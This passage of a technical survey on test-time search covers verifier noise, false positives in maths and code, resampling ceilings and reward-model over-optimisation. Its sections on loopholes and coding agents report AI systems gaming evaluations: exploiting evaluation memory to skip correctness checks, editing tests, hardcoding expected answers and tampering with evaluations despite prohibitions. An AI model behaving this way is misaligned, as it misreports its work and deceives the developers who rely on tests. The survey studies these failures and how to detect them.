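Dalal and colleagues describe over-optimisation with a simple model. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is right, and its quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. The right candidate gets one draw of noise. The best-scoring wrong candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws, which raises its score by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus cancels out the advantage Δ when the number of candidates reaches:

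n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ and about 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much larger pool.

Under this model, search beyond the limit need not do worse than a single sample, contrary to what Dalal and colleagues expect. If Δ equals σ, the limit is below three candidates, but the right candidate in a pool of 16 still has the highest score about 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. Independent noise of equal size makes selection less effective but never worse than chance. Search does real harm only if the verifier systematically overrates certain kinds of wrong solution, which a larger pool is more likely to contain.

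In an example from Song and colleagues, a process reward model scored a step with a calculation mistake at 0.85 and a correct alternative at 0.76. They attribute the error to the wrong step being unlike the reward model's training data.

A narrow beam can still help if the verifier is decent. Dalal and colleagues found that beam search with a width of 4 and a Math-Shepherd process reward model beat a single sample by 8.9 points for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama 3.1 and 3.4 for Qwen2.5. However, the search considered 16 candidates at each step, and they did not compare it with best-of-N.

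### Relying less on the verifier's ranking

Yu and colleagues tried drawing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn. This increased how often a selection kept at least one workable candidate, by about 2 points on GSM8K, up to 6 on MATH and up to 12 on the unseen levels. The best temperature on MATH was 10. If scores run from 0 to 1, the top candidate was then at most 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the bottom one, so a nearly uniform random choice of eight kept a workable candidate more often than the verifier's top eight did. This may be because the top eight were similar and shared the same mistake. Yu and colleagues tested only single selections, so these results don't show how much the final solve rate would improve.

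To account for uncertainty in the value estimate, Yu and colleagues' second paper gave it ten slightly different output layers, which tend to agree on familiar prefixes and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The search selects each candidate by mixing the ten outputs at random and taking the highest result, and repeats this until the beam is full. This occasionally lets uncertain candidates through. On GSM8K with 16 samples, the solve rate rose from 85.8 to 90.5 percent, about the same as repeated sampling at 90.8 percent. With one sample, it fell from 75.4 to 67.8 percent. Yu and colleagues report that the method was ineffective on MATH, where the value estimates were too poor to begin with.

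Song and colleagues measure uncertainty by running a process reward model several times on each candidate with random parts of its network switched off. If the scores vary a lot but the candidate could still be among the best, the search scores it again before deciding whether to keep it. They count this extra scoring toward the computation budget. With Llama 3.1 8B and a Math-Shepherd verifier, accuracy on Math500 averaged 64.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the same search without the uncertainty estimates.

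**Diverse subtrees.** An ordinary beam can fill up with descendants of one early step. Diverse verifier tree search, from Hugging Face's 2024 blog post *Scaling test-time compute*, splits the beam into separate trees and picks the best candidate within each, so a step that the verifier overrates can ruin only its own tree. In Song and colleagues' tests on Math500, this method beat ordinary beam search for all 15 pairings of base model and verifier, by about 2 points on average.

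### Changing the verifier

The choice of verifier often matters more than the choice of search method. The table shows accuracy on Math500 in tests by Song and colleagues, averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 candidate solutions.

| Base model | Verifier | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse subtrees | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math-Shepherd | 61.0 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 64.5 |
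| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork | 66.0 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Math | 66.1 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math-Shepherd | 82.7 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Skywork | 84.9 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 84.6 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 87.7 |

For Llama, replacing the Math-Shepherd verifier with the Qwen one raised beam search's score by 13 points and best-of-N's by 5. Best-of-N beat beam search for four of the study's five base models when the verifier was Math-Shepherd, but beam search won for four of the five with either of the other verifiers.

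Yu and colleagues also trained their process reward model on Math-Shepherd data, which they noticed was noisy and lacked labels for some steps. The very large deficits they found with that verifier may therefore be due as much to the training data as to step-level search.

Several groups are trying to improve the labels. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bias in labels from sampled completions. It also describes a remedy called consensus filtering, which drops labels when different labelling methods disagree. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a verifier on step labels and final answers together. In a beam search of width 4 over Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, with 12 candidates per prefix, that verifier outperformed one trained on final answers alone by 4.9 percent on Math500. A verifier trained on automatically generated step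 labels did much worse than either.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends on the base model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, including models trained to reason at length. The 2026 tests of step-level beam search described above used base models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

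### Right answers with faulty reasoning

All these results count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked what this misses. Human graders read solutions with the right final answer line by line and marked one as a false positive if it had any of four faults:

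- a jump in reasoning, where essential steps are missing
- a logical error, such as an assumption without justification
- a mistake in calculation
- a misunderstanding of a concept or of the problem

The graders could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer. The false positive rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that the graders marked as faulty.

Llama 3.1 70B listed seven steps for solving one problem, carried out none of them, and then gave the correct answer, 245. On another problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was asked for the whole-number part of 1/(∛2 − 1), which is about 3.85. It miscalculated the value as 3.32 but still got the correct answer, 3, after rounding down.

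Wang and colleagues tested general Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics. On 90 AIME problems, the Llama models had much higher false positive rates than the Qwen models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, mainly because Llama skipped more steps and made more logical errors. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose with the difficulty of the problem set. The rates depend on how strictly graders treat missing steps, since a solution can leave out a step without containing a false statement.

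Wang and colleagues tried best-of-N, a reward-weighted vote, diverse subtrees and Monte Carlo tree search, which revisits promising branches. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between automatic and human grading remained. A search can only choose among the solutions that the base model writes, and on a hard problem the model may not write a sound one.

Drawing more samples also raises the chance of getting a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. The solve rate counts any such hit as a success, and Wang and colleagues found that false positives inflated it more than they inflated the accuracy of best-of-N. The solve rate was far above best-of-N's accuracy under automatic grading, but the gap was much smaller under human grading. Lucky answers may therefore account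 for some of repeated sampling's lead in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, although answers to MATH problems are usually harder to guess.

Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically and, as Wang and colleagues point out, uses the final answer to determine whether a completion is correct. A wrong step therefore gets a good label whenever later mistakes cancel it, and a process reward model trained on those labels learns to accept some of the errors it is meant to detect.

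## Resampling code until it passes tests

The simplest way to search for a working program is rejection sampling with unit tests as the verifier. A program, like a mathematics solution, can pass an automatic check and still be wrong. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling that depends on the tests and the base model, not on the amount of computation.

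### The ceiling

Suppose that a share p of the base model's programs for some problem is correct, that correct programs always pass, and that wrong ones pass with probability f. Out of many draws, a share p is correct and passes, while a share (1 − p) × f is wrong and passes. The program that the search returns is correct with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, is 5 percent, then 83 percent of passing programs are correct for a problem that the model solves in 20 percent of its attempts, but only 29 percent are correct for one that it solves in 2 percent. On the harder problem, the model writes 49 wrong programs for every correct one, so 49 wrong programs still pass for every 20 correct ones. For 90 percent of the passing programs on that problem to be correct, f would have to be at most 0.23 percent.

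Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of draws, N. If s = p + (1 − p) × f is the chance that a single draw passes, then:

chance of returning a correct program = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The table applies the formula to the harder problem.

| Programs drawn | At least one is correct | Search returns a correct one | Search returns a wrong one | Nothing passes |
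|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 71% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 29% | 71% | 0% |

With ten draws, the search finds a correct program almost as often as it would with perfect tests. A developer who tried the method with so few draws and counted only the successes would hardly notice the flaw in the tests. With a hundred draws, however, the flaw accounts for most of the results.

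Tests that wrongly reject correct programs can lower the ceiling too. Rejecting half of the correct programs here would lower the ceiling from 29 to 17 percent. If no wrong program can pass, these rejections only lengthen the search.

### Weak tests and weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, each with an extended version that has many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones. For most models, they collected 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

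The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, out of all those that passed the original tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several families of models. For some weak models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, even with unlimited computation.

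Benchmark problems with poor tests caused much of the gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90 percent of passing programs were correct. In one example, a program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

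Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weak models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that happen to satisfy limited tests. Under the formula, a simpler explanation is that weak models write fewer correct programs. Iyengar found that a wrong program is in fact more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote it. A weak model with p = 0.2 and f = 0.05 has a ceiling of 83 percent, while a strong one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.2 has a ceiling of 98 percent, even though its wrong programs pass four times as often.

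The extended tests can also reject correct programs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3 percent of the samples that extended tests reject, but that only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong on inspection. Some problems don't specify what to do with an unusual input. Stroebl and colleagues guarded against the worst cases by removing 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, but the gaps they report may still be somewhat too large.

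### When another attempt is not worth the risk

Returning a wrong program can be worse than returning none, since someone may deploy it, so Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even if computation was free.

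On any single problem, each new draw is as reliable as the one before. The risk rises because easy problems drop out early and hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a small model, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58 percent of the total, and the model solves them 87 percent of the time. It solves the hard ones 13 percent of the time, and a wrong program passes with probability 0.25. Working through their model gives these figures for each attempt, assuming that all earlier attempts failed the tests:

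| Attempt | Chance that the problem is hard | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 13% | 22% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than correct. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, sampling should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is more than about five times the benefit, the model should not be used at all. If the harm is less than 0.6 times the benefit, the user can keep sampling indefinitely.

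The best number of attempts varied a lot between real models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those models when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference and had no data on how much harm a wrong program does in practice.

### Choosing a stricter cut-off

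When a verifier gives scores, as a language-model judge can, the user chooses the minimum score for accepting an answer. Raising this cut-off usually reduces the number of wrong answers accepted, but also the number of correct ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of correct answers accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong answers accepted (the false positive rate) at every cut-off.

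Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and the base model's accuracy fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. With unlimited computation, both methods approach the same limit, which depends on the slope of the curve at its strictest end:

limit = slope × p / (slope × p + 1 − p)

The slope is the ratio of true to false positive rates at very strict cut-offs. A fixed test suite has no cut-off stricter than passing every test, so its slope is 1/f and the formula gives the same ceiling as before. If some correct answers and no wrong ones pass a score's cut-off, resampling can reach perfect accuracy with a finite number of draws.

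Results at a small budget don't reveal this limit. Suppose 20 percent of answers are correct, and two verifiers each accept 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones at a lenient cut-off. With either verifier, 53 percent of accepted answers are correct, and it takes about three draws to get one accepted answer. At a strict cut-off, both accept 45 percent of correct answers, but the first accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and the second only 1 percent. Accuracy stays at 53 percent with the first verifier and rises to 92 percent with the second. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at low budgets can't distinguish such verifiers. Their experiments, on mathematics questions rather than code, showed the same pattern.

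Developers can get around this if they have labelled examples. Iyengar's method estimates the verifier's error rates from a small set of problems with known answers and uses them to divide a budget between models, samples and checks. On new problems it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division chosen in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. But very low error rates take a lot of data to confirm. To be 95 percent sure that f is below the 0.23 percent needed in the earlier example, a developer would have to test about 1,300 wrong programs and see every one fail.

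**Youden's index** is a common summary of a verifier, equal to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, use it to calculate how far rejection sampling falls short of perfect accuracy:

shortfall = (1 − p) × (1 − p × index / s)

Youden's index, the share of correct answers a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, is by itself a poor guide for hard problems. A verifier that accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones has the same index, 0.9, as one that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and no wrong ones. If 2 percent of the model's answers are correct, resampling until one passes can reach at most 28 percent accuracy with the first verifier and 100 percent with the second.

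Mukherjee and colleagues also consider users who limit how far the outputs may depart from the base model's distribution. Plain rejection sampling exceeds a tight limit, so a valid sampler has to return some outputs that the verifier rejects. As the limit loosens, the shortfall first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally levels off. Someone who needs just one working program has no reason to set such a limit.

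**Repeated checks** don't necessarily help. Running the same deterministic tests again gives the same verdict, and taking a majority vote of language-model judges can lower the ceiling. Suppose a judge accepts correct programs 90 percent of the time. One in ten wrong programs is deceptive, and the judge accepts these 70 percent of the time and always rejects the other wrong programs. If 20 percent of programs are correct, one call gives a ceiling of 76 percent. A vote over very many calls gives 71 percent, because it accepts every deceptive program. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

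### How search finds loopholes

In all these formulas, f is an average over the wrong programs the base model writes. A search that adapts to its scores produces different programs, and more of them may pass because of a flaw in the tests.

Suppose a loophole requires four particular edits and the model makes each with probability 1 in 30. A random draw contains all four about once in 810,000 tries. But if every edit raises the score a little, a search that keeps each improvement needs about 30 tries per edit, or 120 in total. Gupta and Joshi describe a direct test of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. A program that deliberately looked for wrong fixes the tests would accept succeeded on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5 percent when it could try repeatedly.

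Ranking programs by measured speed makes the problem worse. If one program in a thousand contains a trick that makes it appear extremely fast, a single random draw will rarely include the trick, but a search that draws a thousand programs and keeps the fastest will return one with the trick about 63 percent of the time.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It used evolutionary search, repeatedly changing and combining the fastest kernels found so far. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch. Before the announcement, the company had thrown out some results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run instead of computing its own.

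Outside analysts then failed to confirm the remaining speedups. In a statement quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company said the system had also found other exploits. It apologised, made the scoring program more robust and promised a revised paper.

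The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), applied evolutionary search to 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for such kernels. The measured speedups kept growing with more attempts, which would have looked like steady progress on a graph of score against computation, but closer inspection showed that they came largely from loopholes. Some kernels appeared 50 to 120 times faster without any real gain.

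*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes loopholes in KernelBench's tests. KernelBench ran the reference kernel before the new one, so a new kernel could retrieve the reference result and return it. Its random inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, and it marked as correct a kernel that used parallel threads incorrectly. In response, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* added more varied random inputs and a guide to ruling out physically impossible speedups.

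A sudden gain on a single benchmark can also reveal a loophole. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on another bug-fixing benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, jumped by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent. No other benchmark showed the same improvement, which led the developers to discover an exploit.

### Cheating by coding agents

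Coding agents can run commands and edit files, so they have more ways to cheat than a model that only writes a program. They may edit the tests or write code that returns the expected answers without doing the task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat in these ways. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

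These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 percent, on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39 percent, and Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75 percent.

Even a low rate of cheating matters if developers keep only the runs that pass. Suppose that runs with cheating always pass the tests and runs without cheating pass only if they solve the task. If c is the rate of cheating and h is the chance that a run without cheating solves the task, the share of passing runs that cheated is c / (c + (1 − c) × h). The table uses Gray Swan's rates for c.

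| Rate of cheating | Honest runs succeed 60% of the time | 10% of the time | 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1% | 7% | 29% |
| 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | 7% | 30% | 68% |
| 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 63% | 91% | 98% |

On a task that honest runs solve 2 percent of the time, a model that cheats in 4.1 percent of runs would produce about two cheats that pass the tests for every honest solution. This is only an illustration, because some tasks offer no opportunity to cheat and some attempts fail. It also assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, which may be too optimistic. In *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, an experiment with four leading models, agents given an impossible coding task often tampered with its evaluation, even when the prompt forbade it.

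### Stricter tests

Adding tests can lower f, but wrong programs that pass the existing tests tend to have faults that similar tests also miss. If each new test instead caught half of the remaining wrong programs, ten tests would cut f from 5 percent to 0.005 percent and raise the ceiling for p = 0.02 from 29 to 99.8 percent. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold increase in the number of HumanEval tests lowered measured solve rates by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent, so the original tests had missed many errors.

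Adding more tests may not help much in detecting cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming tasks in which agents can easily edit the tests or write the expected answers into their code. A language model judging the agents' work was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating. Adding held-out tests, which the agents could not see, improved detection only slightly.

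Writing good tests is also difficult. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9 percent of the tests that language models wrote to repair a weak test suite rejected the known correct solution. These tests reduced false positives but also rejected good programs.

*AdverMCTS*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), looks for tests that the current candidates are likely to fail. It runs two searches side by side:

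1. A solver writes programs. Those that pass the public tests, of which there are at most five, and all tests found so far enter a shared pool.
2. An attacker reads the pool and proposes new inputs. It earns a reward when an input makes two programs in the pool give different outputs, since at least one of them must then be wrong.
3. A language model acts as an arbiter. It decides which output is correct, or discards the input if the problem statement is ambiguous.
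4. The input and its correct output become a new test. The solver's search then avoids the lines of reasoning that led to the programs that fail it.

At the end, the method ranks programs by the public tests and breaks ties with the new ones. Li and colleagues report that the method lowered the false positive rate. In the earlier example, if new tests caught half of the wrong programs that pass and rejected no correct ones, f would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent. The ceiling would rise from 83 to 91 percent for p = 0.2 and from 29 to 45 percent for p = 0.02.

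When every program in the pool makes the same mistake, their outputs agree and the attacker gets no reward. A shared mistake is most likely on hard problems, where the pool may contain no correct program. The arbiter can also give a wrong answer, which would count against correct programs for the rest of the search.

### Training the model on related problems

Better tests reduce f, but the ceiling also depends on p. *Test-Time Self-Play*, by Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), tries to increase p by training a model further for each problem, without using any tests for that problem.

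One copy of the model generates related problems, each with a program that solves it. Running that program on new inputs gives the correct outputs, which serve as tests. A second copy practises on these problems, and the first earns the most reward for problems that the second solves about half the time. For example, if the original problem is to find the greatest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, one practice problem is to find the largest number that divides at least K entries in a list.

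Yoshiyama and colleagues compared this method with rejection sampling, majority voting and a method that improves the prompt. They used Qwen3-8B on recent competition problems that it solved in more than 0 but less than 70 percent of attempts. Each method submitted eight programs per problem, and the score was the share of correct programs among those that a verifier accepted. They ran the comparison with each of seven verifiers. One accepted everything, three rejected 25, 50 and 75 percent of wrong programs respectively, and the others used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both.

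Self-play scored highest with every verifier, and its lead over the best alternative grew as the verifier became weaker. With the verifier that accepted everything, self-play raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. The ceiling formula shows why such a gain is hard to get from weak tests. If 10 percent of the sampled programs for a problem are correct (p = 0.1), a verifier that rejects 75 percent of wrong programs raises accuracy to only 31 percent. Raising p to 0.45 gives 45 percent accuracy without a verifier and 77 percent with the same verifier.

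However, this method requires retraining the model for every problem, which takes far more work than running a few more tests. It also failed when the original model almost never produced a correct solution, which is where false positives limit resampling the most.

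## Picking the best of many answers with a learned reward model

Few tasks come with unit tests, so to improve a chat reply or an explanation, developers usually combine best-of-N with a reward model that they train on human preferences. Quality can then fall as N grows, whereas accuracy with pass-or-fail tests rises and levels off. The decline happens because a larger N selects answers with higher and rarer scores, where the reward model may make its worst mistakes. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking.

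### Why the highest score tends to be too high

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest of many scores selects for both. Suppose scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves that the chosen answer's true quality is on average the correlation times the score, or 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. True quality still rises with the number of samples, but more slowly than it would with a perfect reward model. By the same formula, this reward model needs nearly 3,000 samples to match a perfect one with 16.

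Quality declines only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. In this example, both quality and scores are out of 10:

| Kind of answer | Share of the base model's answers | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Polished but wrong | 1% | 0 | 9 |

Best-of-N returns a polished wrong answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. It returns an ordinary answer only if all N are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.89^N.

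| N | Returns a good answer | Returns a polished wrong one | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 33% | 4% | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 70% | 15% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 8.9 | 0.6 |

True quality peaks at 6.4 when N is 14. The reward model scores 99 answers in 100 exactly right. A developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement.

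### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. The usual summary of the whole shift is the KL divergence. For each answer that best-of-N returns, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier best-of-N made that answer, and then averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the divergence has a simple bound:

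KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, and for N = 1,000 it gives 5.91.

This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has just two answers, each with probability 1/2, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. In the three-answer example, the divergence is 1.48 nats at N = 16. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that N draws almost never include the same one twice, as is typical of long text.

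Over-optimisation can be serious even when the divergence from the base model is small. At N = 16, selection returns the polished wrong answers 15 times as often as the base model does, but they add only 0.40 nats to the divergence.

### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model to represent true quality and optimised against separate "proxy" reward models. The gold score followed a smooth function of the divergence, so they could predict it from the size of the proxy. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the proxy's scores, needed more divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Larger base models gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

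More training data for the reward model raises the peak gold reward, with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the size of the preference dataset from 600 to 300,000 and used N up to 8,192. The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the dataset size (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), so the exact form remains uncertain.

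Reddy M and Karmakar tested newer models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs and scored them without running them, and unit tests measured their true quality. The programs it chose achieved 83.5 percent of the true reward of a perfect choice with two samples, but only 72.9 percent with 32. For a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 85.5 to 82.1 percent, which could be chance. This share can fall even while the absolute quality of the chosen programs rises.

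### When best-of-N is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how close the chosen answer can come to that of an ideal model. Their guarantees depend on two quantities:

- **Reward error, ε².** This is the average squared difference between score and true reward over the base model's answers.
- **Average density ratio, C.** This is how many times likelier the ideal model makes an answer than the base model does, averaged over the ideal model's answers.

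In the three-answer example, ε² is 0.01 × 9², or 0.81. If the ideal model always gives good answers, C is 10, because the base model gives them a tenth of the time.

No method can do well in every case. For any method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, some case leaves it short of the ideal by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove this bound:

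shortfall ≤ R × C / N + √(N × ε²)

Here R is the highest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that the sample contains no answer as good as the ideal model's, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the loss from over-optimisation. For example, if the base model gives a particular answer with probability 1/N, the reward model can overrate that answer by ε × √N without the average squared error exceeding ε². When N is large, about 63 percent of samples of size N contain that answer, so a low average error gives little protection against over-optimisation.

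The best N balances the two terms, giving a shortfall of about (R × C × ε²)^(1/3). If R and C are 1 and ε is 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.046, whereas the limit for the best possible method is on the order of 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N removes this gap in the worst case.

Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal if the largest density ratio is small, not just the average. A moderate N is then enough to find a good answer before over-optimisation does much harm. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers meet this condition when the base model is right reasonably often. If it is right a tenth of the time, an ideal model that only drops the wrong answers makes every right one ten times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both ten.

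### Pessimistic rejection sampling

In best-of-N, the single number N controls both how many answers the search sees and how strongly it favours high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their algorithm takes a number of samples, N, and a caution setting, β:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which the average of max(score − λ, 0) equals β.
3. Draw a fresh batch of N answers and go through them in turn. Reject any that score below λ, and accept each of the others with probability (score − λ) / (R − λ).
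4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random draw if there is none.

In the three-answer example, β = 0.34 gives a cut-off of 5. At this cut-off, the algorithm never accepts an ordinary answer, accepts a good one with probability 0.6, and accepts a polished wrong one with probability 0.8. Good answers are ten times as common as polished wrong ones, so they make up 88 percent of what it returns. The average true quality is 7.1, above best-of-N's peak of 6.4. Increasing N makes the algorithm more likely to accept an answer but doesn't change this average.

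The method avoids the decline because, whatever N is, it makes no answer more than about (R − λ)/β times as likely as under the base model. In the example, that limit is 14.7. Weighting answers by exp(score / β), the more common choice, favours the top scores far more strongly. It may need about exp(R / β) draws and cannot always achieve the same guarantee.

With β near √(ε² / C), the shortfall matches the best possible √(C × ε²) up to a constant. In the example, this rule gives a β of 0.28, which also yields a true quality of about 7. Users rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune β. As N grows, performance may still fall toward the guaranteed level, but not below it. The guarantee covers choosing among whole answers and does not extend to prefixes.

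### Tests of pessimism

Huang and colleagues tested base models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy kept rising.

The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples. Each cell lists the gain for best-of-N first and for the pessimistic method second.

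| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The pessimistic method scored higher than best-of-N in eight of the twelve cases, but only its lead on GSM8K with OASST clearly exceeded the margins of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, which used the best β for each case while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences were small because all three tasks have right-or-wrong answers, for which a well-tuned best-of-N is already near-optimal.

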